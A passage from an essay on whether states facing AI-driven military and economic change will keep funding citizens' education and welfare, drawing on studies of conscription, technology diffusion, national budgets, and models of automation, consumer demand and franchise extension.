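In *Forged Through Fire*, which NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises, John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that ordinary people owe the vote to their usefulness in war. Medieval armies relied on heavy cavalry and needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept power to themselves. Gunpowder weapons required large infantries, and elites had to concede rights to the people who served in them. Ferejohn worries that professional armies, robots and remote warfare have made ordinary people less important to national defence, and that democracy may atrophy unless the state needs them for something else. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the two ask whether the coalition between political inclusion and property will hold if the masses' part in defence shrinks.

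The most direct test supports only part of this. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) covers countries where some men still couldn't vote, and the 47 times these countries extended the vote to more social classes. The chance of an extension in a given year was about 12% for countries with conscription that were at war, 2.3% for countries with conscription that were at peace, and about 1.5% for countries without conscription. Conscription had no such link with votes for women, who were rarely conscripted, so a general trend towards wider voting is an unlikely explanation. However, 47 extensions is a small sample, and the wartime figure probably rests on a handful of them.

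Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other steps towards democracy. They also found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups or collapse into autocracy. Argentina, Greece and Turkey all had coups while they had conscription. Their results are fairly reassuring about Ferejohn's worry, since they suggest that men who won the vote by fighting don't lose it when the state stops drafting them. But those democracies still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

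Other historians of the vote put more weight on unrest at home. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found strong evidence that European governments extended the vote when they feared revolution, and some evidence that war also led them to do so. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, similarly concludes that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it.

The timing is also a problem for the argument from gunpowder. One critic, replying to a 2026 forum post called *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, points out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow. Even if muskets alone did not win men the vote, mass armies may have helped. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers, on average, didn't put much more than 2% of their people into uniform until the age of railways, and most European men got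 the vote in roughly that period.

### Drones and the need for soldiers

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that military power will soon depend mainly on good information and mass-produced smart weapons, citing the wars in Ukraine and Iran as early signs. A state could then build a strong army without popular support, and its robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. The piece is one writer's opinion rather than a study, but the replies to it raise most of the important objections.

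One reply is that an army that depends on drone pilots needs a large class of capable and motivated young people, because flying a drone at the front is demanding and takes a lot of initiative. An army that depends on a few frontier AI models needs far fewer people, perhaps tens of thousands of exceptional engineers. Ukraine currently looks more like the first case, since it uses drones on a huge scale and has still had to conscript men throughout the war. But AI is likely to take over tasks like steering a drone to its target, so the need for pilots may not last.

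Another objection is that an invader that wins its battles must still occupy the country to get much out of it, which takes many soldiers and some cooperation from the people who live there. Robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people that a government is legitimate. The counterargument is that recent invaders have often wanted something more limited, such as destroying an enemy's missiles and air defences, and that a state that wanted only mines and power stations might not care whether the locals cooperated. The critic replies that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the invader was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. That may be true, but it is a reason to keep soldiers and police, who wouldn't obviously need to be well educated.

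European governments still expect to need people for defence. Sweden has brought back conscription, and several other countries have considered it since Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Economics Observatory. It also notes that there is little evidence that conscription improves defence. These governments are planning for wars in the near future, fought with weapons that people still build, repair and command.

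A child who starts school in 2026 will be old enough to enlist in about 2038, so the military case for teaching that child depends on what armies will need then. Even a state that expected to need only 50,000 engineers might have to teach nearly everyone to read and do arithmetic, because nobody can tell which six-year-olds will make the best engineers.

An army might also want educated people as a reserve in case its AI fails. An enemy will try to jam, hack or deceive that AI, and one failure could lose the war. The state could replace lost drones within months if its factories survived, but educating a new generation would take more than a decade. Generals might therefore defend school budgets for some time after machines had become better soldiers than people. How long they did so would depend on how much they trusted the machines and whether another year of school would protect the country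 better than another drone factory.

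## Economic rivalry between states: people or computing power

States need economies that can pay for drone factories, so those that compete over weapons also compete over growth and technology. This rivalry has given governments a separate reason to educate people, because the country with more skilled workers could usually make better use of new machines. Whether that reason still holds once a country has capable AI depends on what the country is short of. A country that lacks people who can put AI to use gains by training them, but one that lacks chips and electricity may fall behind if it spends money on schools while a rival invests in data centres.

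### Ding's case for a wide base of skills

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries become great powers by spreading a new technology through their economies, and that inventing it matters much less. An older view holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating the most innovative industries of its day, such as textiles in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they can raise productivity in almost every part of the economy.

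His main example in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) is electricity. The Soviet Union was a leader in electrical innovation, but by 1970 the United States had spread the technology furthest. Even there, productivity rose only about four decades after the first electric dynamo, because electrification needed further inventions such as the steam turbine.

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that countries are in a "diffusion marathon", in which they will take decades to work AI into their economies. Many people in US national security circles expect a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country builds AGI and gains a permanent lead, and Ding thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. To see who is winning, Ding would look at small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese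 province, rather than at the leading labs and universities. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly expects the largest benefits to go to countries that get from invention to widespread use, whoever has the best model.

A short race to build the most advanced AI and a long race to spread its use through the economy call for different kinds of education. A frontier lab needs perhaps a few thousand exceptional researchers. A furniture maker in Iowa needs someone nearby who knows enough about both furniture and AI to see which jobs to automate and to notice when the software makes a mistake. A country with millions of such firms needs millions of such people, so the long race rewards investment in ordinary schools and community colleges. It also lasts long enough for today's six-year-olds to take part, which the short race would not.

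This argument rests on only a few general-purpose technologies and a few changes in which country led the world, so other explanations could fit the history too. A more serious difficulty is that AI agents may be able to do much of their own installation, by studying a firm's accounts and machines and proposing changes to its owner. Factories needed people to rewire them for electricity, and a country with too few electricians fell behind. If AI needs fewer such people, diffusion could still decide the contest, as Ding argues, without human capital deciding how fast a country diffuses AI.

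### What governments are paying for

China is trying to build up both people and technology. "Investing in people" is a theme of its five-year plan for 2026–2030, though the phrase covers supporting citizens as well as investing in them. Xi Jinping first used it in 2023 to refer to education and training, and it has since grown to include childcare, health care and elderly care, according to Trivium China's *Beijing wants to invest in people* (2026). In the plan, the government promises 1,000 new high schools, 500 vocational schools and 100,000 more undergraduate places at top universities. By 2030 the average working-age adult should have had 11.7 years of education, according to The Star's *China pivots to ‘investing in people’ strategy as growth engine switches gears* (2026).

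China's central and local governments spent 4.34 trillion yuan (about $635 billion) on education in 2025, roughly four times what they spent on science and technology in an average year between 2021 and 2025. Education spending grew by 3.2% in 2025, while total spending grew by 1%. The central government planned to spend more on science and technology in 2026 (426.4 billion yuan, up 10%) than on education (192.5 billion, up 5%), according to the Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), but local governments pay for most schools. China also requires education spending to stay above 4% of GDP and allows it only to rise, both in total and per student.

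Some of the new money goes to very young children, whose schooling takes the longest to produce an economic return. China's central government allocated 45.8 billion yuan to preschools in 2026, 38% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China allocates 45.8b yuan to support preschool education* (2026). About 14 million children had their fees for the last year of preschool waived or reduced in 2025. Parents also receive 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, a subsidy that isn't tied to the child's education.

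China's efforts to invest in people may not amount to much. Spending on science and technology at all levels of government rose by 27% between 2019 and 2025, defence by almost half and social security by 51%, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026). Yet China's social spending was only about 11% of GDP, against 31% in Germany and 20% in Bulgaria, and more than a third of the social security budget goes on pensions for public officials. Tax revenue grew by only 0.8% in 2025. Trivium China had expected the government to borrow to invest in people, as it has for infrastructure, and concludes that "investing in people" will remain a slogan until the government puts more money into it.

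China gives mainly domestic reasons for investing in people. Xinhua's *China doubles down on "investing in people" for demand-led growth* (2026) explains that infrastructure and machinery now bring lower returns and that the government wants people to spend more at home. Rivalry with the United States shows more clearly in AI schooling, where Chinese leaders hope that early exposure will produce the inventors they need to compete. The Chinese Ministry of Education's 2024 notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, aims to make AI lessons "basically universal" by 2030 in these schools, which almost 200 million children attend. Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities now have binding plans, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation*. Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year in every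 grade, and two regions intend to test AI literacy in school entrance exams by 2027.

China's AI lessons seem to have cost little so far. Authorities committed at least $31 million, or about 15 cents per pupil, to classroom equipment, teacher training and learning platforms over the past year, according to procurement records cited in UA.News' *China plans to introduce AI literacy for schoolchildren by 2030*. The true figure must be higher, since the records are incomplete and schools can teach AI with staff they already have. Some of the planned spending also has little to do with skills, such as the better classroom surveillance of teachers and students included in the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026).

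The United States has no comparable national programme. Reuters, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that US guidance on AI education is decentralised and non-binding, with no dedicated funding. This suggests that the federal government has not treated widespread AI skills as a matter of national strength. It is weak evidence of how much the country spends on education, because states and towns pay for most schools.

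The Trump administration's AI action plan identifies slow adoption as the main obstacle, which is close to Ding's view. But Ding told the South China Morning Post that the administration has done much more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI. An opinion piece in DC Journal criticises the plan for mentioning community colleges only once, although more than half of America's 37 million science and technology workers are skilled technicians who may not need a university degree. The country already has libraries, colleges and advice centres for farmers and small businesses that could teach people to use AI. But about 100 experts who met to discuss this found that these networks lack the staff, training and steady funding to do it, according to SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report*.

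South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, like China, are running short of workers. Zhuang (2026), in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, describes governments that see AI as a way to get more from the workers they have, since birth rates are low and voters resist immigration. These countries have plenty of graduates but too few people in services, skilled trades and factories. For now, AI and people are complements, because a country with few young workers has good reason to make each of them productive. But a government that builds robots because it can't find enough nurses will need fewer nurses once the robots work well.

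All this is consistent with Ding's view that rivals will want a broad base of skills, but none of these governments yet has AI that can do nearly everything. Their budgets also leave out most national spending on compute, because private companies build many of the data centres.

### Dividing a budget between people and compute

A simple model shows when rivalry would turn a state against its schools. Suppose a state wants as much national strength as possible and divides a fixed budget between *P*, spending on people's skills, and *C*, spending on compute. A dollar of compute does *r* times as much as a dollar of skills. The elasticity of substitution is *s*, and strength is

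$$\left(P^{\frac{s-1}{s}}+(rC)^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

The best split is the one where the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of strength. That gives people a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+r^{\,s-1}}$$

| Best share for people | *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 | *r* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 (complements) | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| *s* = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *s* = 2 (substitutes) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

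Better compute therefore raises the share of spending that should go to people when the two are complements. If every useful computer needs a skilled operator, and computers have become cheap, the state should spend nearly everything on operators. When the two are close substitutes, better compute raises the share that should go to compute instead. Restrepo's model of wages after AGI is an extreme case of substitution, because people and compute add together. If *s* is infinite and *r* is above 1, the best share for people is zero.

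A state that spent only 1% of its budget on education could still pay for good schools if the budget became large enough. Rich countries now devote 11.4% of government spending to education, so a state that cut this to 1% would need a budget 11.4 times as large to spend the same amount. Its budget would reach that size in a little over nine years if it grew by 30% a year, and in 82 years if it grew by 3%.

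But compute would keep improving in the meantime. When *s* is 2 and *r* is large, the amount spent on people is roughly the budget divided by *r*. If *r* doubles every time the budget doubles, spending on people stays constant. And if teachers' pay or land prices rise with national income, the same money buys less schooling.

The model also shows how strongly rivalry would press states to spend less on people. With *s* at 2 and *r* at 100, a state maximises its strength by spending 1% on people. It loses 1.6% of that strength if it spends 5%, and 13% if it spends 20%. A government with other reasons to educate its people could accept such losses unless it was in a very close contest.

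Nobody knows what *s* will be, and a wrong guess could leave a state much weaker. Suppose a government believes that *s* is 2 and puts 1% of its budget into people, but the true figure is 0.5. It ends up with about 1.2% of the strength it could have had. The opposite mistake, spending 91% on people when they are substitutes for compute, leaves it with about 16%. The model is far too simple to take these figures literally, but the asymmetry makes sense, since compute that nobody can operate adds very little strength when the two are complements. A cautious government would therefore keep funding schools until it was fairly sure it didn't need them.

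### Whether competition drives support to zero

Laine's fear that less scrupulous states will drive down what humane ones spend applies to pensions and basic incomes as well as schools. Suppose an AI economy grows by 30% a year if the state reinvests all its output in more AI, and that growth falls in proportion to the share spent on citizens. A state spending 20% on them would then grow by 24% a year. After 20 years, states that began at the same size would compare like this:

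| Share spent on citizens | Size of economy (start = 1) | Spending on citizens that year | Size of a rival that spends nothing, relative to this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 181 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 151 | 7.5 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 119 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74 | 14.8 | 2.6 |

A state can therefore be fairly generous without falling far behind. Governments in rich countries now spend roughly 20% of GDP on social protection and health. A state that spent only 1% would, after 20 years, be spending 1.8 times its original GDP on its people, which is nine times as much as 20% of its original GDP. Its ruthless rival would be only about 5% larger.

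In the first year, people would receive 1% of the economy, a twentieth of what they receive today, and the amount wouldn't match today's until the twelfth year. If people still depended on the state during those years, many would suffer badly or die. A state that kept spending 20% would avoid this, but its rival's economy would end up 2.6 times as large as its own.

The gap is large because growth is very fast. If full reinvestment gave 3% growth a year, the rival would be only 12% larger after 20 years than a state that spent 20% on supporting its citizens. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against supporting citizens only if AI makes the economy grow many times faster than it does now, and that is also when support is easiest to afford.

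### How much strength a state needs

An economy 2.6 times as large doesn't necessarily let a rival conquer or coerce anyone. Many countries have lived for generations beside far larger neighbours, and a state that can inflict terrible damage on an attacker doesn't need to match it in size. Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises a Chinese argument that China should seek "approximate parity" with the United States by keeping pace where it matters most, rather than try to crush its opponent. A state with that aim can stop racing once it is secure and spend its remaining resources on its people.

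This is less comforting if a small lead in AI can become a decisive military advantage, as believers in the sprint expect. A state might then cut spending on everything else for a few years to gain that advantage first. But cutting schools and pensions would do little to help if companies were short of chips or electricity, because a government can't quickly turn the savings into more of either.

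Alliances also help. For about 23 years, three allies that each spend 20% on their citizens would together be larger than a single rival that spends nothing on its own. But the allies would have to trust one another, and the rival could also find allies, so an alliance only delays the point at which the rival overtakes them.

Treaties could slow the race. RAND researchers think the arrival of AGI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China but could also give both a reason to cooperate, though cooperation would take deliberate diplomacy. Rivals might agree to limit the growth of compute, or to spend at least a minimum share of output on their people. Each would be strongly tempted to cheat. If two states promised to spend 20% of output on their people and one spent only 10%, its economy would be about 60% larger than the other's after 20 years. Cuts to pensions would be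 hard to hide, though, because pensioners would notice them.

The growth calculation also assumes that a state can usefully reinvest everything it doesn't spend on people. New data centres need sites, power stations and chip factories, which take time to build. If a state can usefully reinvest only 60% of its output, it can spend the other 40% on citizens without slowing its growth. These limits would probably tighten as growth went on, because an economy that multiplied 190-fold would need a great deal of energy and material.

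A state that neglects its people also doesn't necessarily reinvest the money it saves. Its rulers may keep that money for themselves, as Obiang's circle did in Equatorial Guinea, in which case the economy won't grow faster than those of other states.

### Whether markets still need educated people

Even a state that cared only about winning might keep its schools if its markets needed educated citizens to work well, for example to innovate. A company that wants a brilliant chip designer, like an army that wants engineers, benefits when the state has educated everyone who might become one. If AI designers were as good as human ones, the company could run as many copies of the best one as its chips allowed, and nobody would need to search the population for talent.

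People would still know things that AI companies didn't, such as what their town lacks or what annoys them about their kitchen. Markets already collect this knowledge through what people buy and complain about, and most of it doesn't require a degree. The small businesses Ding describes need employees who know more than this, as long as they rely on them to work out what AI can do for the business. Rithmire and Chen, whose work the HBS AI Institute describes, find that China's priority has been to deploy AI across many sectors and stages of physical production. This work is slow and specific to each setting, so China has a reason to want capable technicians until robots and software can do it.

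The need to oversee AI is a better reason to expect lasting demand for skills. *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a course at Miami Dade College where a student has a language model draft a reply to a customer, tests it for accuracy and privacy, and records what the model got wrong. In a Carnegie Endowment review of the debate about AI and jobs, Tawil places the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who expect AI to take more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably. They expect workers to move into supervising AI and into tasks that complement it during that time. Others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to do those tasks reliably within five to ten years and to displace workers faster than new jobs appear.

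The number of supervisors a country needs depends on how much AI work each of them can check. Suppose AI does the work of 50 million people. If one person can check ten AI workers, the country needs 5 million supervisors, enough to justify a large education system. If one person can check a thousand, it needs only 50,000. If AI then does a hundred times as much work, the number goes back up to 5 million. For oversight to support mass education, the amount of AI work that needs checking has to grow at least as fast as the amount each person can check.

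Competition could also weaken demand for people to check AI's work. A firm that checks less can work faster, and AI can check other AI. People would still be worth their pay where errors are very expensive and where AI systems are likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Citizens may also want humans in charge for reasons unrelated to efficiency, but those reasons wouldn't come from economic rivalry.

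### If foreign AI is cut off

A country that imports its AI can lose it if the supplier withdraws it or a foreign government bans exports. This risk gives importers, but not exporters, a reason to educate people who can keep hospitals, banks and ministries running after a cut-off.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a cut-off that lasts two years. During that time, output falls by 60% without skilled people and by 30% with them. The skills then save an average of 1.2% of GDP a year, so the state could reasonably spend up to that much on maintaining them, which is about a quarter of what rich countries now spend on education. The figures are invented, but a moderate risk of a very bad event can justify a good deal of schooling.

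A country could also insure itself against a cut-off by building its own data centres and storing models that it can run without the supplier's permission. A few thousand engineers could keep these running until the chips wore out. If these measures limited the fall in output to 20% without widespread skills and 10% with them, those skills would be worth only 0.4% of GDP a year.

China is responding to dependence by spending on both. The Chinese Ministry of Finance lists "greater self-reliance" in science and technology among its aims for 2026, and plans to raise the central government's basic research spending by 16.3%. It wants to promote independent innovation and the training of Chinese scientists and engineers together. But most of this training is for top specialists, so it would do little to help an ordinary clinic that had lost its AI.

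The skills that help a country spread AI may also differ from those it would need without AI. UA.News reports a study of nearly 27,000 Chinese teenagers in which AI use was associated with 18% higher homework grades but a 20% decline in monthly exam results over six months. The study doesn't show that AI caused the decline, and weaker pupils may have used it more. At a rural school in Funan County, which is short of qualified teachers, AI tutors ask pupils questions before giving them answers. A state that wanted resilience would need more teaching of this kind and have to pay doctors, accountants and engineers to keep practising without AI.

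## Whether business owners need paying customers

Many people find it reassuring that even if businesses stop needing people's skills, they still have to sell what their machines make. If AI took everyone's wages, nobody could buy anything, so companies and governments would have to keep ordinary people prosperous out of self-interest. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) asks where the demand for AI will come from once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and complains that people in the industry have no answer.

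The argument is older than today's AI. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford, who held that a mass-market economy must decline once machines do most jobs, because its workers are also its customers. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over the fishing, the workers all pick coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. If machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and demand falls to the owners' 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

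### Why no single company would pay for its customers

Companies may foresee that replacing workers will lose them customers and still do it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that sell to one another's workers. Suppose ten firms share a market, and one of them can replace a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $40,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the ten firms' goods. Replacing the worker saves the firm $10,000 and cuts the ten firms' combined sales by $17,500, but the firm bears only a tenth of that loss, or $1,750. Every firm has the same incentive, so they all replace their workers and all end up poorer.

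A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole loss. Neither a basic income nor a tax on profits would change the ten firms' decisions, because they don't affect what a firm gains by automating one more job. Retraining would help by getting people into new jobs, but labour-replacing AI would leave few jobs to retrain for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation itself would fully solve the problem.

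If AI were nearly free, however, replacing the worker would save almost $50,000, and the firms would still lose only $17,500 in sales. The owners as a group would then gain from dismissing workers who are also their customers, though they might prefer to do it more slowly.

No company will support the public just to protect its own sales. Owners would have to act together through the state, which works less well in a country whose companies sell mainly abroad, as those in the oil states do.

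### Saint-Paul's model

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out what owners would do if they controlled the state. The model goes like this:

1. Everyone ranks goods in the same order, from necessities up to luxuries, and buys one of each until the money runs out.
2. Anyone can make any good by an old method that takes *c*<sub>O</sub> units of unskilled labour per item. Each good also has a modern method, which belongs to a single owner. It takes only *c*<sub>N</sub> units per item but needs a fixed team of skilled staff.
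3. Competition from the old method keeps the price at *c*<sub>O</sub>, so the owner makes *c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub> on each item. This covers the cost of the skilled staff only if enough people buy the good.
4. Skilled staff earn more than other workers and buy goods further up the ranking. They are the middle class that makes it profitable to mass-produce those goods.
5. AI replaces the skilled staff, and only the existing owners can use it. Their fixed costs disappear, but so does the middle class. Everyone now earns the same income *l* from unskilled labour.
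6. The owners can tax profits at a rate *t* and pay everyone a basic income *z*. Alternatively, they can block AI to keep the skilled jobs, which Saint-Paul calls "post-Fordism".

With AI in use, people can afford (*l* + *z*)/*c*<sub>O</sub> goods. The tax has to cover the basic income, so *z* equals *t*(*c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>N</sub>) times the number of goods sold. Together these give the number of mass-produced goods as

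$$\frac{l}{c_O(1-t)+t\,c_N}$$

Suppose that *l* is 1, *c*<sub>O</sub> is 1 and *c*<sub>N</sub> is 0.5:

| Profit tax | Range of goods mass-produced | Basic income | Profit per good after tax | Total profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One third | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| One half | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without a tax, the owner of the good at 1.2 in the ranking sells nothing, because people run out of money at 1. A tax of one third gives people just enough money to reach this good, and its owner makes a profit of 0.33. A higher tax would only reduce that profit, so this owner prefers a rate of one third. The owner of a necessity, such as the good at 0.8, already sells to everyone without a tax and prefers to have none.

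Owners as a group lose from a basic income. Paying out 0.2 raises their profits before tax by only 0.1, because half of what people spend covers the cost of making the goods. The owners between 1 and 1.2 gain about 0.07 in total, while the makers of necessities lose about 0.17. An owner gains from giving customers money to spend only when other owners provide most of it.

### One decisive owner or competing lobbies

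Whether people get a basic income therefore depends on which owners have power. If the owner of the good at 1.2 decides alone, people get a basic income of 0.2. This owner prefers that to blocking AI, because the tax costs less than the skilled staff would. But if the state could collect at most 20% of profits, people could afford only 1.11 goods. An owner who had made money from the good before AI would then prefer to block AI and keep the middle class. Saint-Paul suggests that giving workers some influence would have much the same effect as choosing a decisive owner further up the ranking.

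The outcome is harsher when owners compete by offering money to a self-interested policymaker. The policy that yields the highest total profit wins, which is AI with no basic income. Makers of necessities outbid makers of luxuries because they have more profit to protect. If public pressure made a high tax unavoidable once AI arrived, the same lobbies might pay to block AI. They might also do so if owners valued staying in business for its own sake, because those facing ruin would pay more to avoid it.

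In Saint-Paul's model, each owner has only one product, whereas many real investors hold shares in hundreds of companies. Someone who owned a little of everything would care about total profit, and so would want no basic income even if they alone controlled the government. The lobbying result therefore probably better describes what wealthy investors would want, though founders with most of their wealth in one company might behave more like the decisive owner.

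Cheaper production would make owners less opposed to a basic income. If the production cost *c*<sub>N</sub> fell to zero, every dollar they paid out would come back as profit, and their total profit would be 1 at any tax rate below 100%. As a group, they would have no financial reason to refuse or grant a basic income.

Saint-Paul's AI also leaves unskilled work to people. With labour-replacing AI, *l* would be zero, and the formula then gives no mass-produced goods at any tax rate. People without wages buy nothing, so there are no profits to tax and no basic income to start them buying. The model measures costs in human labour, so it can't describe such an economy properly, but the problem seems real. The first payments would have to come from another source, such as land or sales to other companies, and owners would get back at most what they had put in.

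### Customers don't need schooling

Even an owner who wants people to have a basic income has no reason to want them educated. Once AI does the skilled work in Saint-Paul's model, skill earns nothing and people stop acquiring it. Only blocking AI would keep education profitable. A company makes the same profit on a sale whether or not the customer finished school. The model doesn't include public spending on schools, but a state run by these owners would at most support citizens, with no reason to invest in their education.

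People could still buy schooling. The owner of a chain of private schools would want families to have enough money for the fees, just as a carmaker would want them to have enough for a car. The schools would then teach whatever parents would pay for, whether or not it made their children more productive.

### Production without mass consumers

Saint-Paul leaves out the owners' spending because there are too few owners to affect the sales of any one good. But owners want customers' money for what it can buy. On Imas's island, the economy shrinks when the workers lose their jobs, yet the owners still have all the fish and coconuts they want. If they wanted something else, such as a bigger harbour or a rocket, they could use the idle machines to make it without first selling anything to anyone.

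In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect companies to depend on ordinary consumers for only a short time, and then to trade with one another and with governments. A café chain would lose its market, while landlords and energy companies would do better than ever. Rich people might want to colonise Mars, states would want to control territory, and almost everyone with power would want security, which can absorb a great deal of output.

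Much of the economy might eventually run without human customers. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each could buy the other's output and keep growing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a milder version in which people stay as rich as they are now, but almost all economic activity goes into AI operations such as building computing infrastructure. GDP keeps rising, so a government that watched only GDP wouldn't notice that its citizens had stopped mattering as customers.

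This would be a big change from today. According to Moody's Analytics figures in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the top 10% of Americans by income did 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025. Moody's had estimated 49.2% before it changed its method. Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited in Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026), puts the wealthiest households' share at about 40% for the past 25 years. On any of these figures, everyone else does more than half of the spending. Many people in the top tenth live on salaries from work that AI could do, so the share of spending funded by income from capital must be smaller than the top tenth's share.

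### Whether investment can replace lost customers

If owners neither spent nor invested the money that used to go to workers, output could fall sharply. In an example by Imas, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%, and output falls from 100 to about 52. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half.

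Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. It would require almost complete automation, owners with nothing more they wanted to buy, no useful investments left and a government that did nothing. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Imas expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it, and favours a public fund that pays every citizen a share of the returns on capital.

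Investing more than half of output would be very unusual for an ordinary economy, but states racing to build AI would probably invest about that much. A state trying to outgrow its rivals always has a use for more power stations, so the rivalry that might make schools a poor investment would also make mass consumers less necessary.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation can cause a slump if governments and central banks don't respond, because it moves income from workers to capitalists, who spend less of it. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, which at first works mainly by getting firms to invest more. This stops working if rates reach zero, as they might once the first wave of investment is over, so Fornaro and Wolf also recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Those would help only people whom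 firms would still hire at some wage.

More investment doesn't always make a country richer. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) simulates an economy in which automation makes capital wear out faster. Replacing worn-out capital takes 11% of output with no automation and 35% at the highest level simulated, while consumption falls from 89% of output to 58%. Total output also falls by about a fifth, so people consume only about half as much as they would without automation, although one group's income from work rises.

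Owners may also need ordinary people's savings for a while, which help pay for new machines. Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which better software eventually lowers wages, so young people save less and the country has less to invest. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

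In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when owners stop needing workers' savings. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and needs to invest 26 a year to keep automating. Workers earn 60 and save a tenth of it, while owners earn 40 and save half, so together they save exactly 26. Once owners earn 52, they can pay for all the investment themselves, even though workers still earn 48. Owners remain independent of workers' savings only if their own savings keep up as further automation gets more expensive. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors who plan ahead may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

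### What decides the matter

The customer argument depends mainly on two assumptions about owners: that they want little beyond what they already have, and that they can't move their wealth out of businesses that serve the public. The first is doubtful for rich people and even more doubtful for states with rivals. The second is realistic for a few years, because owners can't quickly turn a chain of cafés into a rocket factory. But over several decades, they could stop replacing the cafés and build whatever people with money wanted instead.

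Consumer businesses therefore have the most reason to lobby for a basic income early in the transition, while they still have a lot to lose. They also have the most money for lobbying then, because their profits shrink as they lose customers.

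## Votes, unrest and the cost of neglecting citizens

Even without businesses lobbying for them, citizens can vote a government out, stop work or revolt. If governments fund schools and pensions because they fear this, they might keep doing so after they stop needing anyone's labour. But AI could also give governments much less reason to fear their citizens.

### Why elites gave away the vote

In the nineteenth century, most Western elites extended the vote to people who would use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent revolution. The threat of revolution alone does not explain why elites extended the vote instead of paying the poor to stay quiet.

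They answer that the poor wouldn't have believed the payments would last. Revolt is possible only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. An elite will promise a lot while there are crowds in the streets, but a year later the crowds have gone home and the elite still sets the taxes. Once poor people have the vote, they can set the taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

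Suppose the average income is 100. Four-fifths of people are poor and have 50 each, while the elite have 300 each. The state can't tax more than 40%, because above that people would move their income out of its reach. A revolt would succeed but destroy half the economy, and the poor would divide what was left. If the elite instead keep power and pay the highest possible transfers whenever revolt is possible, this is worth as much to a poor person as a steady yearly income of

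$$(1-t)h+tH-\beta(1-q)\,t\,(H-h)$$

where *h* is their own income, *H* the average income, *t* the tax rate and *q* the chance in any year that revolt is possible. *β* measures how much people care about next year compared with this year, and is 0.9 here. The last term is what they expect to lose when the danger passes and the elite stop paying.

| Outcome for a poor person | Equivalent yearly income |
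|---|---|
| No concessions | 50 |
| Elite's promise, if revolt is possible one year in ten | 53.8 |
| Revolt | 62.5 |
| Elite's promise, if revolt is possible eight years in ten | 66.4 |
| The vote | 70 |

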